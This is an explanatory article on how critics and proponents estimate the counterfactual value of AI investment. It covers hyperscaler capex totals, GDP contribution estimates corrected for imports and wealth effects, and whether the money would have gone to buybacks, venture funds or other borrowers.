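# The counterfactual value of AI investment: how critics and proponents estimate it

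## What does it mean to say that AI money could have gone elsewhere?

The counterfactual value of AI investment is the difference between what spending on artificial intelligence (AI) brings to society and what the same resources would have brought if nobody had spent them on AI. Most of the money goes into data centres, buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Companies record this spending as capital expenditure, or capex, which covers long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Much of it comes from the hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies that build most AI data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta.

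Critics of the AI boom argue that the hundreds of billions of dollars a year spent on it could have done more good in other uses. Proponents answer that the money would not have gone to those uses, or that AI is worth more than whatever it displaces. Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "the money could have gone elsewhere", which combines claims about finance, physical resources and value, each of which can be true while the others are false.

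### Dollars, resources and value

The claim about finance is that the same dollars would have funded something else. Dollars are fungible, meaning their owner can move them from one use to another without loss. A company that cancels a data centre can buy another firm, repay debt or pay its shareholders. Microsoft (2026) reported on its July earnings call that it had returned over $43 billion to shareholders in the financial year to June, and it could have returned more with a smaller building programme. Knowing where the dollars would have gone requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the spending.

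The claim about physical resources is that the workers and materials used for AI would otherwise have made something else. These resources are much less fungible than dollars. An electrician can wire a hospital instead of a data centre, but a factory line for AI chips cannot switch to making vaccines. Spending also transfers money rather than using it up. When a cloud company buys a field, the farmer can spend the cash, but others can no longer use the field. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that AI spending may displace other investment both by raising borrowing costs and by taking up finite physical resources, such as a plot of land that might have held a warehouse.

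Spending can also differ in size from the real resources it uses. Microsoft's capital expenditure was $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, a figure the company said included the effect of higher component prices. Any part of that spending that covers higher chip prices becomes income for chip suppliers. It takes no extra steel or labour from other uses, but it still counts in every headline total.

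Even if the dollars and the electricians would both have gone to something else, that doesn't show the alternative would have been worth more. Economists call the value of the best use a resource would otherwise have had its opportunity cost. If the only other bidder for the land was a warehouse company, the opportunity cost of the data centre is the value of the warehouse, even if a clinic would have been much better. A critic who compares AI with the best use anyone can imagine and a proponent who compares it with the most likely one may agree on every fact and still reach different conclusions.

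The value of an investment also depends on whose gains count. The private return is what the investors earn, and the social return is the gain to everyone, including the investors. The difference is spillovers, the benefits or costs to other people, such as a customer who gets a service for far less than it is worth to her or a neighbour who pays more for electricity. Because of spillovers, an investment can lose money for its owners and still benefit society. Writers who think this happens in some manias call them productive bubbles. Any comparison between investments therefore needs social returns on both sides. Comparing the private return on data centres with the social return on medical research, or the reverse, makes the result depend on the choice of measure.

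Spending on AI can reduce or increase other investment. Crowding out is a fall in other investment caused by one sector's demand for funds or materials, as when a builder shelves a block of flats because cement or credit has become too expensive. Crowding in is a rise in other investment caused by one sector's spending, as when a utility builds a power line to serve a new data centre and a factory then opens beside it. Donors and governments face the same problem on a smaller scale. They use the term additionality for the result a payment causes beyond what would have happened without it. A grant to a laboratory that would have found the money anyway has little additionality, even if the laboratory is very good.

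### How much money is at stake

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use company filings and forecasts to add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle for a model of economic growth. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $150 billion in 2023, before the boom began. It rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and the forecasts they collected for 2026 came to about $755 billion.

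Company results since then have raised the figure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of cloud companies' spending, puts the first four firms' combined October forecasts for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion. Those four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion (Holloway, 2026, *Oracle Q1 Results*), but its financial year runs to May 2027, so adding its forecast to the others would mix different periods.

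| Capex, $ billion | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, forecasts collected by June | 2026, latest company forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | 90–95 (year to May 2027) |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | roughly 810–835 |

Wachter and Wachter calculate that $755 billion would equal 2.4% of American GDP. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. They warn that the 2.4% figure is approximate, since it divides the companies' worldwide spending by the GDP of one country.

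That mismatch is one of several reasons why published totals disagree. A figure of about $600 billion for AI investment in the United States need not contradict a company total of $800 billion, because hyperscalers also build abroad and spend on things other than AI. The 31 data centres that Microsoft added in a single quarter were on five continents. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, semiconductors and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and the company's capex also includes its retail warehouses. Wachter and Wachter treat the whole $155 billion spent in 2022 as the level before the boom. Their forecast for 2026 is exactly $600 billion higher, and that increase is arguably a better measure of what the boom has added, although it is still a worldwide number.

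Other differences push the total up. The five-company count leaves out Elon Musk's xAI and the "neoclouds", smaller firms that own data centres and rent out computing power. xAI and four neoclouds spent about $38 billion in 2025. When a hyperscaler rents from a neocloud, it books the rent as a running cost, so none of that capacity appears in its own capex.

Accounting rules alone can shift a company's reported capex by billions. Microsoft's capex includes finance leases, which are long leases that accountants treat much like purchases, but excludes operating leases, which they treat as ordinary rent. In July 2026 it lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. A lease of a given length now covers less of a building's life, so more of the company's future leases will count as operating leases. This change moved its 2026 forecast to about $175 billion, though its underlying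 investment plans stayed the same. The later cut to about $170 billion was a real change in timing. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that the company attributed it to outside suppliers delivering capacity late.

Economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, reach a much lower number using the national accounts, the official statistics of output and spending. In *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025) count only sites in the United States and leave out software. They add the cost of the buildings to business purchases of computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend, assuming that firms would have bought the trend amount of laptops and servers anyway. Using records of planned and current construction projects, they projected that this investment would rise from an annual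 rate of about $60 billion at the end of 2024 to $370 billion by the second quarter of 2026. Announced plans alone are a poor guide to investment. Their total value passed $1 trillion in the autumn of 2025, but developers have historically abandoned about a third of data-centre projects at the planning stage.

Which of these counts to use depends on the argument. The company totals suit an argument about what the firms' shareholders gave up. The domestic count better suits an argument about American electricians or loans to American house-builders, where the global count would exaggerate the displacement.

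All of these figures, though, are gross. Net investment is what remains after replacing assets that have worn out or become obsolete, and in AI the difference between gross and net is large. Alphabet told investors, in remarks that Fitzgerald reproduces, that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which have useful lives of around six years. A company that owns $60 billion of such equipment, evenly spread in age, has to spend about $10 billion a year just to keep what it has.

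### The accounting

The claims about dollars, resources and value fit into one line of arithmetic. For each dollar that goes into AI,

net value = b_A − Σ s_i × b_i

Here b_A is the social value of a dollar of AI investment, meaning its benefits to everyone minus its harms, with future gains discounted to today's money. Σ means "add up over all the sources". Each source i is something that shrinks, or stops lying idle, because the dollar went to AI. The displacement share s_i is the fraction of the AI dollar drawn from that source, and b_i is the social value of a dollar there. The shares add up to 1 because every dollar's worth of resources must come from somewhere.

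AI investment can draw on four sources, each with its own cost. The first is other investment, such as the factories, houses and software that firms would have paid for instead, and its cost is the social return on those projects. The second is household consumption. By convention, a dollar of it is worth a dollar, though anyone who thinks a poor family's dollar counts for more than a rich one's will want to adjust that. The third is foreign funds, which let a country invest without cutting its own spending at the time. Their owners expect interest, dividends or a share of the profits, so the cost is the return owed abroad. The fourth is idle resources, such as an unemployed builder's time, which would have produced nothing, so their cost is close to zero.

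To illustrate the calculation with invented numbers, suppose two people agree that a dollar of AI investment is worth $1.20 but disagree about what AI spending displaces.

| Source | Value of a dollar there (b) | Share, first person | Cost | Share, second person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other investment | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| Consumption | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Foreign funds | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
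| Idle resources | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.0 | 1.08 | 1.0 | 1.23 |
| Net value of AI (1.2 less total cost) | | | +0.12 | | −0.03 |

Someone who thinks 30 cents of each AI dollar comes out of consumption finds a net gain of 12 cents on the dollar. Someone who thinks the same 30 cents comes out of other investment finds a net loss of 3 cents. Their results differ even though they assign AI the same value. AI breaks even when the share from other investment is 0.54, with consumption making up the difference.

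Changing the value of the alternatives can produce the same reversal. If we keep the shares assumed by the person who favours AI but value a dollar of other investment at 2.0 instead of 1.5, the cost rises to 1.23 and AI again falls short by 3 cents. An argument about the social return on ordinary investment, which has nothing to do with AI, can therefore determine whether AI comes out ahead.

Evidence about displacement does not always matter, however. With the values in the table, the choice between the two sets of shares changes the answer only if a dollar of AI is worth between 1.08 and 1.23. Someone who values it at 1.3 would approve of the spending under either set, and someone who values it at 1.0 would reject it under both. If a dollar of AI were worth more than 1.5, the highest value of any alternative, it would be worth more than whatever it displaced, provided that it did not increase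 spending on one alternative by taking money from another.

When AI investment prompts other investment, an effect called crowding in, the share for other investment is negative. For example, if each dollar of AI investment prompts 10 cents of other investment, that share is −0.1 and the remaining sources have to supply $1.10. If 60 cents comes from consumption, 40 cents from abroad and 10 cents from idle resources, the total cost falls to 89 cents and AI's net gain is 31 cents.

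How to count foreign funds depends on whose welfare is being measured. For an American asking whether the boom is good for the United States, the return owed abroad is the whole cost of that money. For someone who cares about people everywhere, that return is a transfer between countries, and the cost is whatever the foreign savers would otherwise have funded at home. The 30 cents then has to be reassigned to the other sources, this time abroad, where their values may be higher or lower than in the United States.

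The shares for one more dollar may differ from the average over the whole boom. The first data centres may have hired builders who had little other work, and the latest may have hired builders whom hospitals and housing developers also wanted. The average is appropriate for judging the entire $755 billion, but a decision about whether to spend another billion next year depends on the shares for that extra billion, which are likely to be less favourable once idle resources have run out.

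## Would the economy have grown without the AI boom?

The best-known answer comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated in September 2025 that investment in information-processing equipment and software was only 4% of US gross domestic product (GDP) but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of that year. The rest of the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. Lichtenberg (2025) turned this result into a claim about a world with no data centres in the headline *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*. Estevão (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, made a similar claim about the third quarter of 2025: "Stripped of AI, GDP would have been markedly weaker."

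Furman's figures break down actual growth by category. Economists calculate a category's contribution by multiplying its share of GDP by its growth rate, so a category that makes up 4% of GDP and grows by 25% contributes one percentage point. Subtracting that point from total growth gives the contribution of everything else. This remainder equals growth without the boom only if everything else would have grown at the same pace.

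Shares of growth are also easy to misread. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) lists the figures for 2025. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and grew at 3.8% in the second. The average was 1.6%, so Furman's 92% was worth about 1.5 points. Consumer spending contributed 0.4 and 1.7 points in those quarters, or about two thirds of growth by the same method. The two shares add up to more than 150% because other items, including housing and other construction, reduced the total. In the third quarter the economy grew at 4.3%, and 1.5 points would have been only about a third of that.

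Spending's contribution to growth depends on how much the spending changes, not on its level. If the hyperscalers spent as much next year as this year, their contribution to growth would fall to zero, although they would still use as much land and as many chips and electricians.

### Subtracting the imports

GDP counts only domestic production, so statisticians add up all spending, including spending on foreign goods, and subtract imports. Carpinelli and her colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that a current AI server rack costs about $3 million, and that the land, building, power and cooling it needs bring the total to $4.5 million. If the rack is imported, American investment rises by $4.5 million, imports by $3 million and GDP by $1.5 million.

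Subtracting technology imports removes most of the headline effect. In the first quarter of 2025, when imports of computers and parts grew at an annual rate of 236%, it cut the contribution of technology investment to growth from more than 1 percentage point to almost 0.3. The corrected figures for the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the corrected contribution averaged around 20% of growth over the nine months, though their rounded quarterly figures imply nearer 15%. When they added up the output of technology industries instead of spending on technology, they got higher figures for the first two quarters, 0.5 and 0.7 points, partly because this method includes sales from existing data centres.

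Subtracting every imported computer from the equipment firms installed can remove too much. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that importers stocked up in early 2025 before new tariffs. Machines still in warehouses count as inventories, which these tallies leave out, so the subtraction makes that quarter look too weak. Official statistics may also miss some AI servers by treating them as parts used up in production instead of long-lived equipment.

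Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) use a broader definition in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They count software, data-centre buildings, power facilities and computers, then subtract net imports of computers and parts, excluding the share they estimate goes to consumers. They acknowledge that the power category includes plenty of investment unrelated to AI. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that, by their estimates, spending added 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 and net imports subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14. In the first quarter of 2026, the net contribution was 0.73 points, about a third of the 2.1% growth rate. Because the net figure rose fivefold from one quarter to the next, a single quarter's estimate is weak evidence.

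The lowest estimates come from Goldman Sachs. In January 2026 its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said AI investment had added "basically zero" to American growth in 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. By September, Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) put the net contribution at about 0.1 points. Both estimates use measured GDP. The bank also estimates a "true GDP" that allows for what official statistics miss, and Lichtenberg (2025) reported AI's contribution to it in *AI has added $160 billion to 'true GDP' since 2022*.

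Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes the estimate of zero. The investment research firm argues that it leaves out data-centre buildings, equipment other than computers, and the AI services that national accounts treat as investment. Including these, Morningstar estimates that AI added 0.4 points to growth in 2025, or 0.6 after correcting for undercounted equipment. The forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics is closer to Goldman's estimate. It attributed 0.3 of the 2.5 points of average growth in the first three quarters of 2025 to AI-related sectors, according to Edwards (2026) in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*. In May, Pantheon Macroeconomics (2026) put the direct boost at only around 0.2 points, because some technology spending has nothing to do with AI and much of it goes on imports.

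Estimates of technology's share of growth depend on what is counted, even over the same period. Knightley, in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, calculates that share for the year to the second quarter of 2026 in three ways. Counting all information-processing equipment, software and data-centre construction gives 50%. Counting only computers and software gives 44%, and subtracting net imports from that leaves 36%. Estimates also depend on the denominator. According to an S&P estimate in the World Economic Forum's *How data centres and AI are becoming a new engine of growth*, data centres and related technology accounted for 80% of the rise in private domestic demand in the first half of 2025, but domestic demand includes spending on imports.

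In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and software at 9.6%, according to the government's first estimate (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). The second estimate raised both AI investment and AI imports, and economist Menzie Chinn's Econbrowser post, *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), finds that the two roughly cancelled out. Chinn's count leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, the part of AI investment that relies most on American workers.

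| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Points added to annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Lichtenberg | First half of 2025 | Information equipment and software, before imports | About 1.5 |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Technology investment less technology imports | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Pantheon, in Edwards | First three quarters of 2025 | AI-related sectors | 0.3 |
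| Morningstar | 2025 | AI investment, including buildings and AI services | 0.4 |
| Soto and colleagues | Last quarter of 2025; first quarter of 2026 | Software, data centres, power and computers less net computer imports | 0.14; 0.73 |
| Pantheon Macroeconomics | May 2026 | Direct boost from AI investment | 0.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | September 2026 | Net contribution to measured GDP | 0.1 |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers and software less computer and chip imports | Near zero |

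### What would have filled the gap

Even a perfect correction for imports would not settle how much the economy would have grown without the AI boom, because other spending would also have been different. Furman himself thought that interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and that extra growth in other sectors could "in very rough terms" have replaced about half of the growth the boom supplied. By his numbers, the economy would then have grown a little under 0.9% in the first half of 2025, compared with the actual 1.6% and the headline figure of 0.1%.

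The one-half figure is a guess, and the right fraction depends on how much spare capacity the economy has and how the central bank behaves. In a deep recession, idle builders might have stayed idle without the AI boom. Near full employment, a central bank that wants stable inflation raises interest rates above what they would have been without the growth in AI spending. Morningstar points out that the boom's main effect could then be higher interest rates, with little change in GDP. Goldman's economists think people exaggerate both AI's contribution to growth and the activity it displaces, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026).

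When part of an AI dollar goes on imports, it can leave GDP unchanged by displacing less than a dollar of other spending. Suppose two thirds of the dollar goes on foreign servers, as with the $4.5 million installation, so that it adds 33 cents to American output. If it also raises borrowing costs enough to stop 33 cents' worth of house-building, nearly all of which American firms would have done, the net effect on GDP is about zero.

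### Spending from share prices

The third correction raises the estimate, because AI has pushed up share prices and people who feel richer spend more. AI firms made up 24% of the American stock market's value in 2022 and 40% in 2025, according to *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks.

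Knightley estimates how much AI raised consumer spending by making households wealthier. American households' financial assets grew by $33 trillion between late 2022 and mid-2026. He assumes they spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, a low figure because the richest fifth, who own most of the wealth, spend less than a cent. That gives about $500 billion over three and a half years, or 0.44% of GDP at an annual rate. Building up to that level of spending would have added only about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth. He overstates the effect by attributing the whole increase in wealth to AI, but understates it by treating the 1.5 cents as spent once. Economists usually mean extra spending every year for as long as the wealth lasts, which would make the effect more than three times as large.

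Other estimates are higher. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites work by Bigot and Espic that attributes about half of 2025's 2% consumption growth to rising wealth. Chinn calculates that if household wealth stopped growing, GDP growth would fall by about two thirds of a percentage point. That is more than most of the net investment figures in the table, though it covers wealth gains from any cause. The pattern continued in the third quarter of 2026, when consumer spending rose at a 3.8% rate although total wages had grown only 0.6% after inflation over the previous year. Baker thinks stock gains among richer households and people drawing on their savings explain much of the difference.

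A rough calculation for the first half of 2025 combines the three corrections. After subtracting imports, technology investment contributed about 0.45 percentage points to growth. Assuming AI caused half of the wealth gains, the extra consumption added another 0.33, for a total of nearly 0.8. Without the boom, the economy would still have grown by about 0.8% if no other spending had replaced that contribution, 1.2% if other spending had replaced half of it, and 1.6% if it had replaced all of it. All three rates are well above 0.1%, so the American economy would probably have grown without the boom, though more slowly.

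### Does a boom leave the economy growing faster?

These estimates measure how much AI spending adds to orders and incomes at home in the short run, and how much growth might be lost if it stopped. They don't measure whether the money was well spent, because statisticians value new investment at what the buyer paid. A billion dollars spent on a data centre that nobody ever uses adds as much to this year's GDP as a billion spent on a hospital. The import correction excludes servers made in Taiwan or Mexico, but Americans still have to pay for them, either with exports or with a return on foreign funds.

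Some of the benefit appears in GDP later, when data centres sell their services. A consumer's chatbot subscription counts as consumption, while a company's subscription is an input that shows up only through what the company produces with it. Carpinelli and colleagues found that cloud firms were charging $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year for a rack that costs $4.5 million to install, so a fully used data centre could earn back its cost in about a year. From this they infer that AI services could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment itself. They use list prices, which ignore discounts on long contracts, and assume that final users buy a large share of the services.

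In *Financing the AI boom*, BIS economists Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) examined six earlier investment booms: Japanese commercial property in the 1980s, American technology in the 1990s, mining in Australia, oil in Canada, and two American oil booms starting in 1974 and 2003. They compared average growth during each boom with growth in the year after it ended and with the average over the following five years. Growth slowed by more than 1 percentage point on average in the first year. The five-year comparison gave little evidence that booms raise growth in the medium term, even when new technology drives them. The sharpest slowdown followed the dot-com boom, although that boom was small relative to GDP. In January 2026 the economists put AI investment at about 1% of American GDP, half the size of the dot-com increase.

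The BIS result counts against the idea that a boom makes an economy grow faster for years afterwards, but it does not show that the booms had no lasting effect. Suppose an economy that normally grows at 2% a year grows at 3% during a five-year boom and then returns to 2%. The BIS comparison would show growth falling by one point, even though the economy would remain about 5% larger than it would have been without the boom. The sample is also small, only one of the six booms was in information technology, and a property crash or a fall in oil prices can slow growth for reasons that have little to do with whether the investment was useful. Measuring the lasting effect would require an estimate of how each country would have grown without its boom, which the BIS comparison does not include.

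## Where would the money have gone instead?

How much other spending would have replaced AI investment depends partly on who pays for AI and what else they would have done with the money. Hyperscalers have paid for most of their data centres from their profits. Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young private companies, have backed many of the firms that develop AI models. Since late 2025, lenders have covered a growing part of the cost. Each group can move its money only to certain uses, and some can move it much faster than others.

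### The hyperscalers' own cash

A company that builds fewer data centres can keep the cash, spend it on other projects or pay it to shareholders, either as dividends to all of them or by buying back shares from those willing to sell. Dividends tend to commit a company for years, while managers can change the timing and size of buybacks, as the Cato Institute explains. When cash runs short, companies usually cut buybacks before dividends.

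*微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低* (李, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle cut share buybacks by 80% because of AI spending, and gives their combined figures for the first nine months of 2026. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates before it pays for investment, and free cash flow is what remains after capex. The 2025 figures for operating cash flow and capex are approximate because they are calculated backwards from the reported growth rate.

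| First nine months, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 421 | 543 | +122 |
| Capex | 277 | 557 | +280 |
| Free cash flow | 143.5 | −14.0 | −157.5 |
| Buybacks | 81.8 | 13.6 | −68.2 |
| Dividends | 33.9 | 37.0 | +3.1 |
| Left after buybacks and dividends | 27.8 | −64.6 | −92.4 |

Growth in operating cash flow covered about 44 cents of each extra dollar of capital spending, and smaller payouts to shareholders covered 23 cents. The other 33 cents came from saving less, drawing on reserves, borrowing and selling new shares.

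That split shows how the firms funded the extra capex, which isn't quite the same as what they gave up. Without the extra data centres, they would also have had the $122 billion increase in operating cash flow to use elsewhere. In 2025 they paid out 27.4% of their operating cash flow to shareholders. At that rate they would have paid out about $149 billion in 2026 instead of $51 billion, a difference of roughly $98 billion, or 35 cents for each extra dollar of capex.

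This estimate could be too high or too low. Some of the operating cash flow came from selling AI computing power, and the firms would have earned less without the boom. But AI spending was probably already holding down payouts in 2025. Goldman Sachs analysts found that buybacks by seven of the largest technology companies did not grow in the second quarter of that year, and they blamed AI spending (Fortune, 2025).

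Alphabet and Meta account for nearly all of the fall in buybacks. Together they bought back $66.5 billion of shares in the first nine months of 2025 and none in the same months of 2026. Alphabet had bought its own shares for 33 quarters in a row before it stopped, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet's $200 Billion AI Binge Has Killed Its Stock Buyback Machine* (2026). Amazon has the largest capex budget of the five, but it pays no dividend and has not bought back shares since 2022, so without its data centres it would probably have kept more cash, funded other projects or borrowed less.

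Other companies kept buying back shares. Buybacks worldwide rose 26.8% in a year to $572 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and technology companies overtook financial firms as the largest source (Investment Week, *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials*, 2026). Companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed firms, bought back $249 billion of shares in the third quarter of 2025 alone (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2025). At that pace, the five firms' $68 billion cut equals about 9% of nine months' buybacks. Shareholders as a group still had plenty of cash to reinvest, though less than they would have had without the boom.

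### What shareholders do with the cash

When a company buys back its shares, the shareholders who sell decide what to do with the money. If a pension fund sells its Alphabet shares back to Alphabet and buys existing shares in a shoe company, the cash goes to whoever sold those shares. The cash pays for something new only when someone who receives it spends it or buys newly issued shares or bonds.

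Fried and Wang (2018) tried to measure this circulation in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, responding to critics who thought payouts were depriving American companies of money to invest. S&P 500 firms paid shareholders $7 trillion between 2007 and 2016, equal to 96% of their profits. But the same firms issued $3.3 trillion of shares, so their net payout was $3.7 trillion. Listed companies outside the index took in $407 billion more from shareholders than they paid out. On these figures, they absorbed about 11 cents of each net dollar that the S&P 500 firms returned.

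Private companies may have absorbed much of the rest. Fried and Wang point out that venture capital and private equity funds were raising more than $200 billion a year, while net payouts by all listed firms averaged about $330 billion. They concede that tracing money into private companies is difficult. The two flows are similar in size, but that does not show that the payouts went into the funds, because the funds also raise money from foreign investors and new pension contributions.

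Share issues are also a poor guide to new investment. Listed firms issued about $2.3 trillion of shares to employees as pay over the decade and sold only about $1.6 trillion directly for cash. An employee who sells those shares may spend the money on a house or a holiday. Much of what looks like capital returning to companies is therefore employee pay.

If the hyperscalers had kept the cash, it would probably have gone into bank deposits and government debt. American listed firms held $3.3 trillion in cash and short-term investments in 2007 and $4.9 trillion in 2016. Fried and Wang infer that the companies had run out of attractive projects. This supports proponents of AI spending, since it suggests that the boom did not displace many good projects inside the same firms. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when the hyperscalers had less cash to spare and every project had to compete with AI.

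### Venture capital

Crunchbase, a company that tracks start-up funding, counted $425 billion of venture investment worldwide in 2025, up from $328 billion in 2024. AI companies received $211 billion, about half, compared with $114 billion, or about 35%, the year before. So other companies received $214 billion in both years. In the first quarter of 2026, AI's share rose to about 80%, or $242 billion out of $300 billion. Other start-ups received the remaining $58 billion, slightly more than their quarterly average in 2025.

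AI's share of start-up funding rose because the total grew, not because funding for other start-ups fell. AI may still have displaced other investment, since funding for other start-ups might have grown without it. Climate and biotechnology start-ups raised far more in 2021 than in the following years, but their decline began when interest rates rose in 2022, before most of the AI money arrived. AI therefore cannot have started the decline, though it may have slowed the recovery. Part of the shift may also reflect a change of label, because a company that uses AI to design drugs can be counted as an AI company.

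The largest deals did not draw on ordinary venture funds. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, raised $122 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank had committed $110 billion. Without that round, AI's share of the quarter's venture funding would have been about two thirds. If Amazon had not bought a stake in OpenAI, it would more likely have built another data centre than invested in a battery start-up.

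Contracts and partners' expertise limit where ordinary venture funds can invest. A fund typically raises money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families for a term of about ten years, under a contract that says what sort of company it may invest in. An AI fund, for example, cannot switch to vaccines. Generalist funds have more freedom, but their partners mostly know software, so if AI companies had not existed, many would probably have backed other software companies or invested more slowly.

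The investors behind the funds can make larger changes, but they do so gradually. An endowment might decide to hold 10% of its assets in venture capital and review that figure every few years. If AI had offered no attractive investments, the endowment could have chosen a climate fund when its managers next raised money. It could also have lowered the 10% and bought bonds or listed shares, which would have taken that money out of start-ups.

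### From cash to debt

Until 2025 the large technology firms paid for capex almost entirely from retained profits, which largely insulated the building programme from conditions in credit markets, according to *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's research blog, Liberty Street Economics. In the third quarter of 2025 their capex exceeded their operating cash flow for the first time, and they then raised over $100 billion of new debt. Wells's *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (2026) reports that Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon issued nearly $90 billion of bonds in the last quarter of that year alone.

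The gap widened in 2026. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) reports that in the third quarter Amazon spent about $33.5 billion more than its operations brought in, Alphabet $9.1 billion more and Meta $2.1 billion more, while Microsoft had $18.6 billion left over. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the quarter, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Besides data centres, its shortfall came from building up stocks of the AI chips it sells to other companies and from paying a European Union fine of $5.2 billion.

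王 reports that S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating firm, expects the six largest builders, including SpaceX, to have negative cash flow after investment in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

Some of the borrowing does not appear on the hyperscalers' own balance sheets. A separate company borrows to build a data centre, the hyperscaler agrees to rent it, and lenders rely on the rent for repayment. Wells describes a $29 billion expansion for Meta that used $26 billion of debt and $3 billion of equity. xAI planned to buy $20 billion of Nvidia chips with up to $12.5 billion of debt. A company's reported bond sales therefore understate how much its projects draw from lenders.

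AI companies compete with other firms for money more directly when they borrow than when they spend retained profits. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion to invest in corporate bonds this year and limits how much it will lend to any one industry. If Alphabet and Meta offer $40 billion of new bonds, insurers will buy them all only at a higher interest rate, which a railway company selling bonds in the same month then has to match. If Alphabet instead pays for a data centre from its profits, the railway company is affected only through what Alphabet's shareholders would have done with the cash.

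That difference depends on frictions. If shareholders would have put every dollar of their buybacks straight into bonds, Alphabet's decision to keep the money would reduce the supply of credit by as much as a bond sale of the same size would increase demand for it. In practice, some shareholders would spend part of the cash, some would buy existing shares, and many would take months to decide. Retained profits therefore compete with other borrowers less quickly and less completely than a bond sale does.

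American investment has followed a pattern consistent with crowding out. Chinn's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (Econbrowser, 2026) shows that investment in information equipment and software kept growing through the third quarter of 2026 despite high interest rates, while business investment outside the AI-related categories was below its recent peak. Chinn expects AI capex to become more sensitive to interest rates, perhaps dramatically so, as the hyperscalers borrow more. But the weakness elsewhere could also come from tariffs or from high rates that AI did not cause, and comparing the two trends can't distinguish between these explanations.

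### Evidence from earlier booms and busts

To test whether investment in one sector displaces investment in another, economists look for an event that changed the supply of money in the first sector for reasons unrelated to prospects in the second. They then check whether investment in the second sector changed.

Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, studied the oil price collapse of 1986, when crude lost about half its value within months. He looked at 40 non-oil divisions of 26 oil companies, leaving out divisions whose profits rose and fell with the oil price. The companies cut investment in these divisions compared with the typical firm in the same industries, which suggests that companies cannot always raise money for a good project. The cuts fell mainly on divisions that the rest of the company had subsidised the year before.

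The result implies that a company can shift cash between its businesses, and that outside money does not fully replace that cash. Applied to AI, it suggests that a hyperscaler's other businesses could lose out when data centres absorb its cash, starting with those that cannot pay for themselves. The comparison is loose because oil companies in 1986 had suddenly become poorer, while the hyperscalers had record operating cash flow in 2026 and could borrow on terms that few oil companies of the 1980s could get. The sample was also small and covered a single shock.

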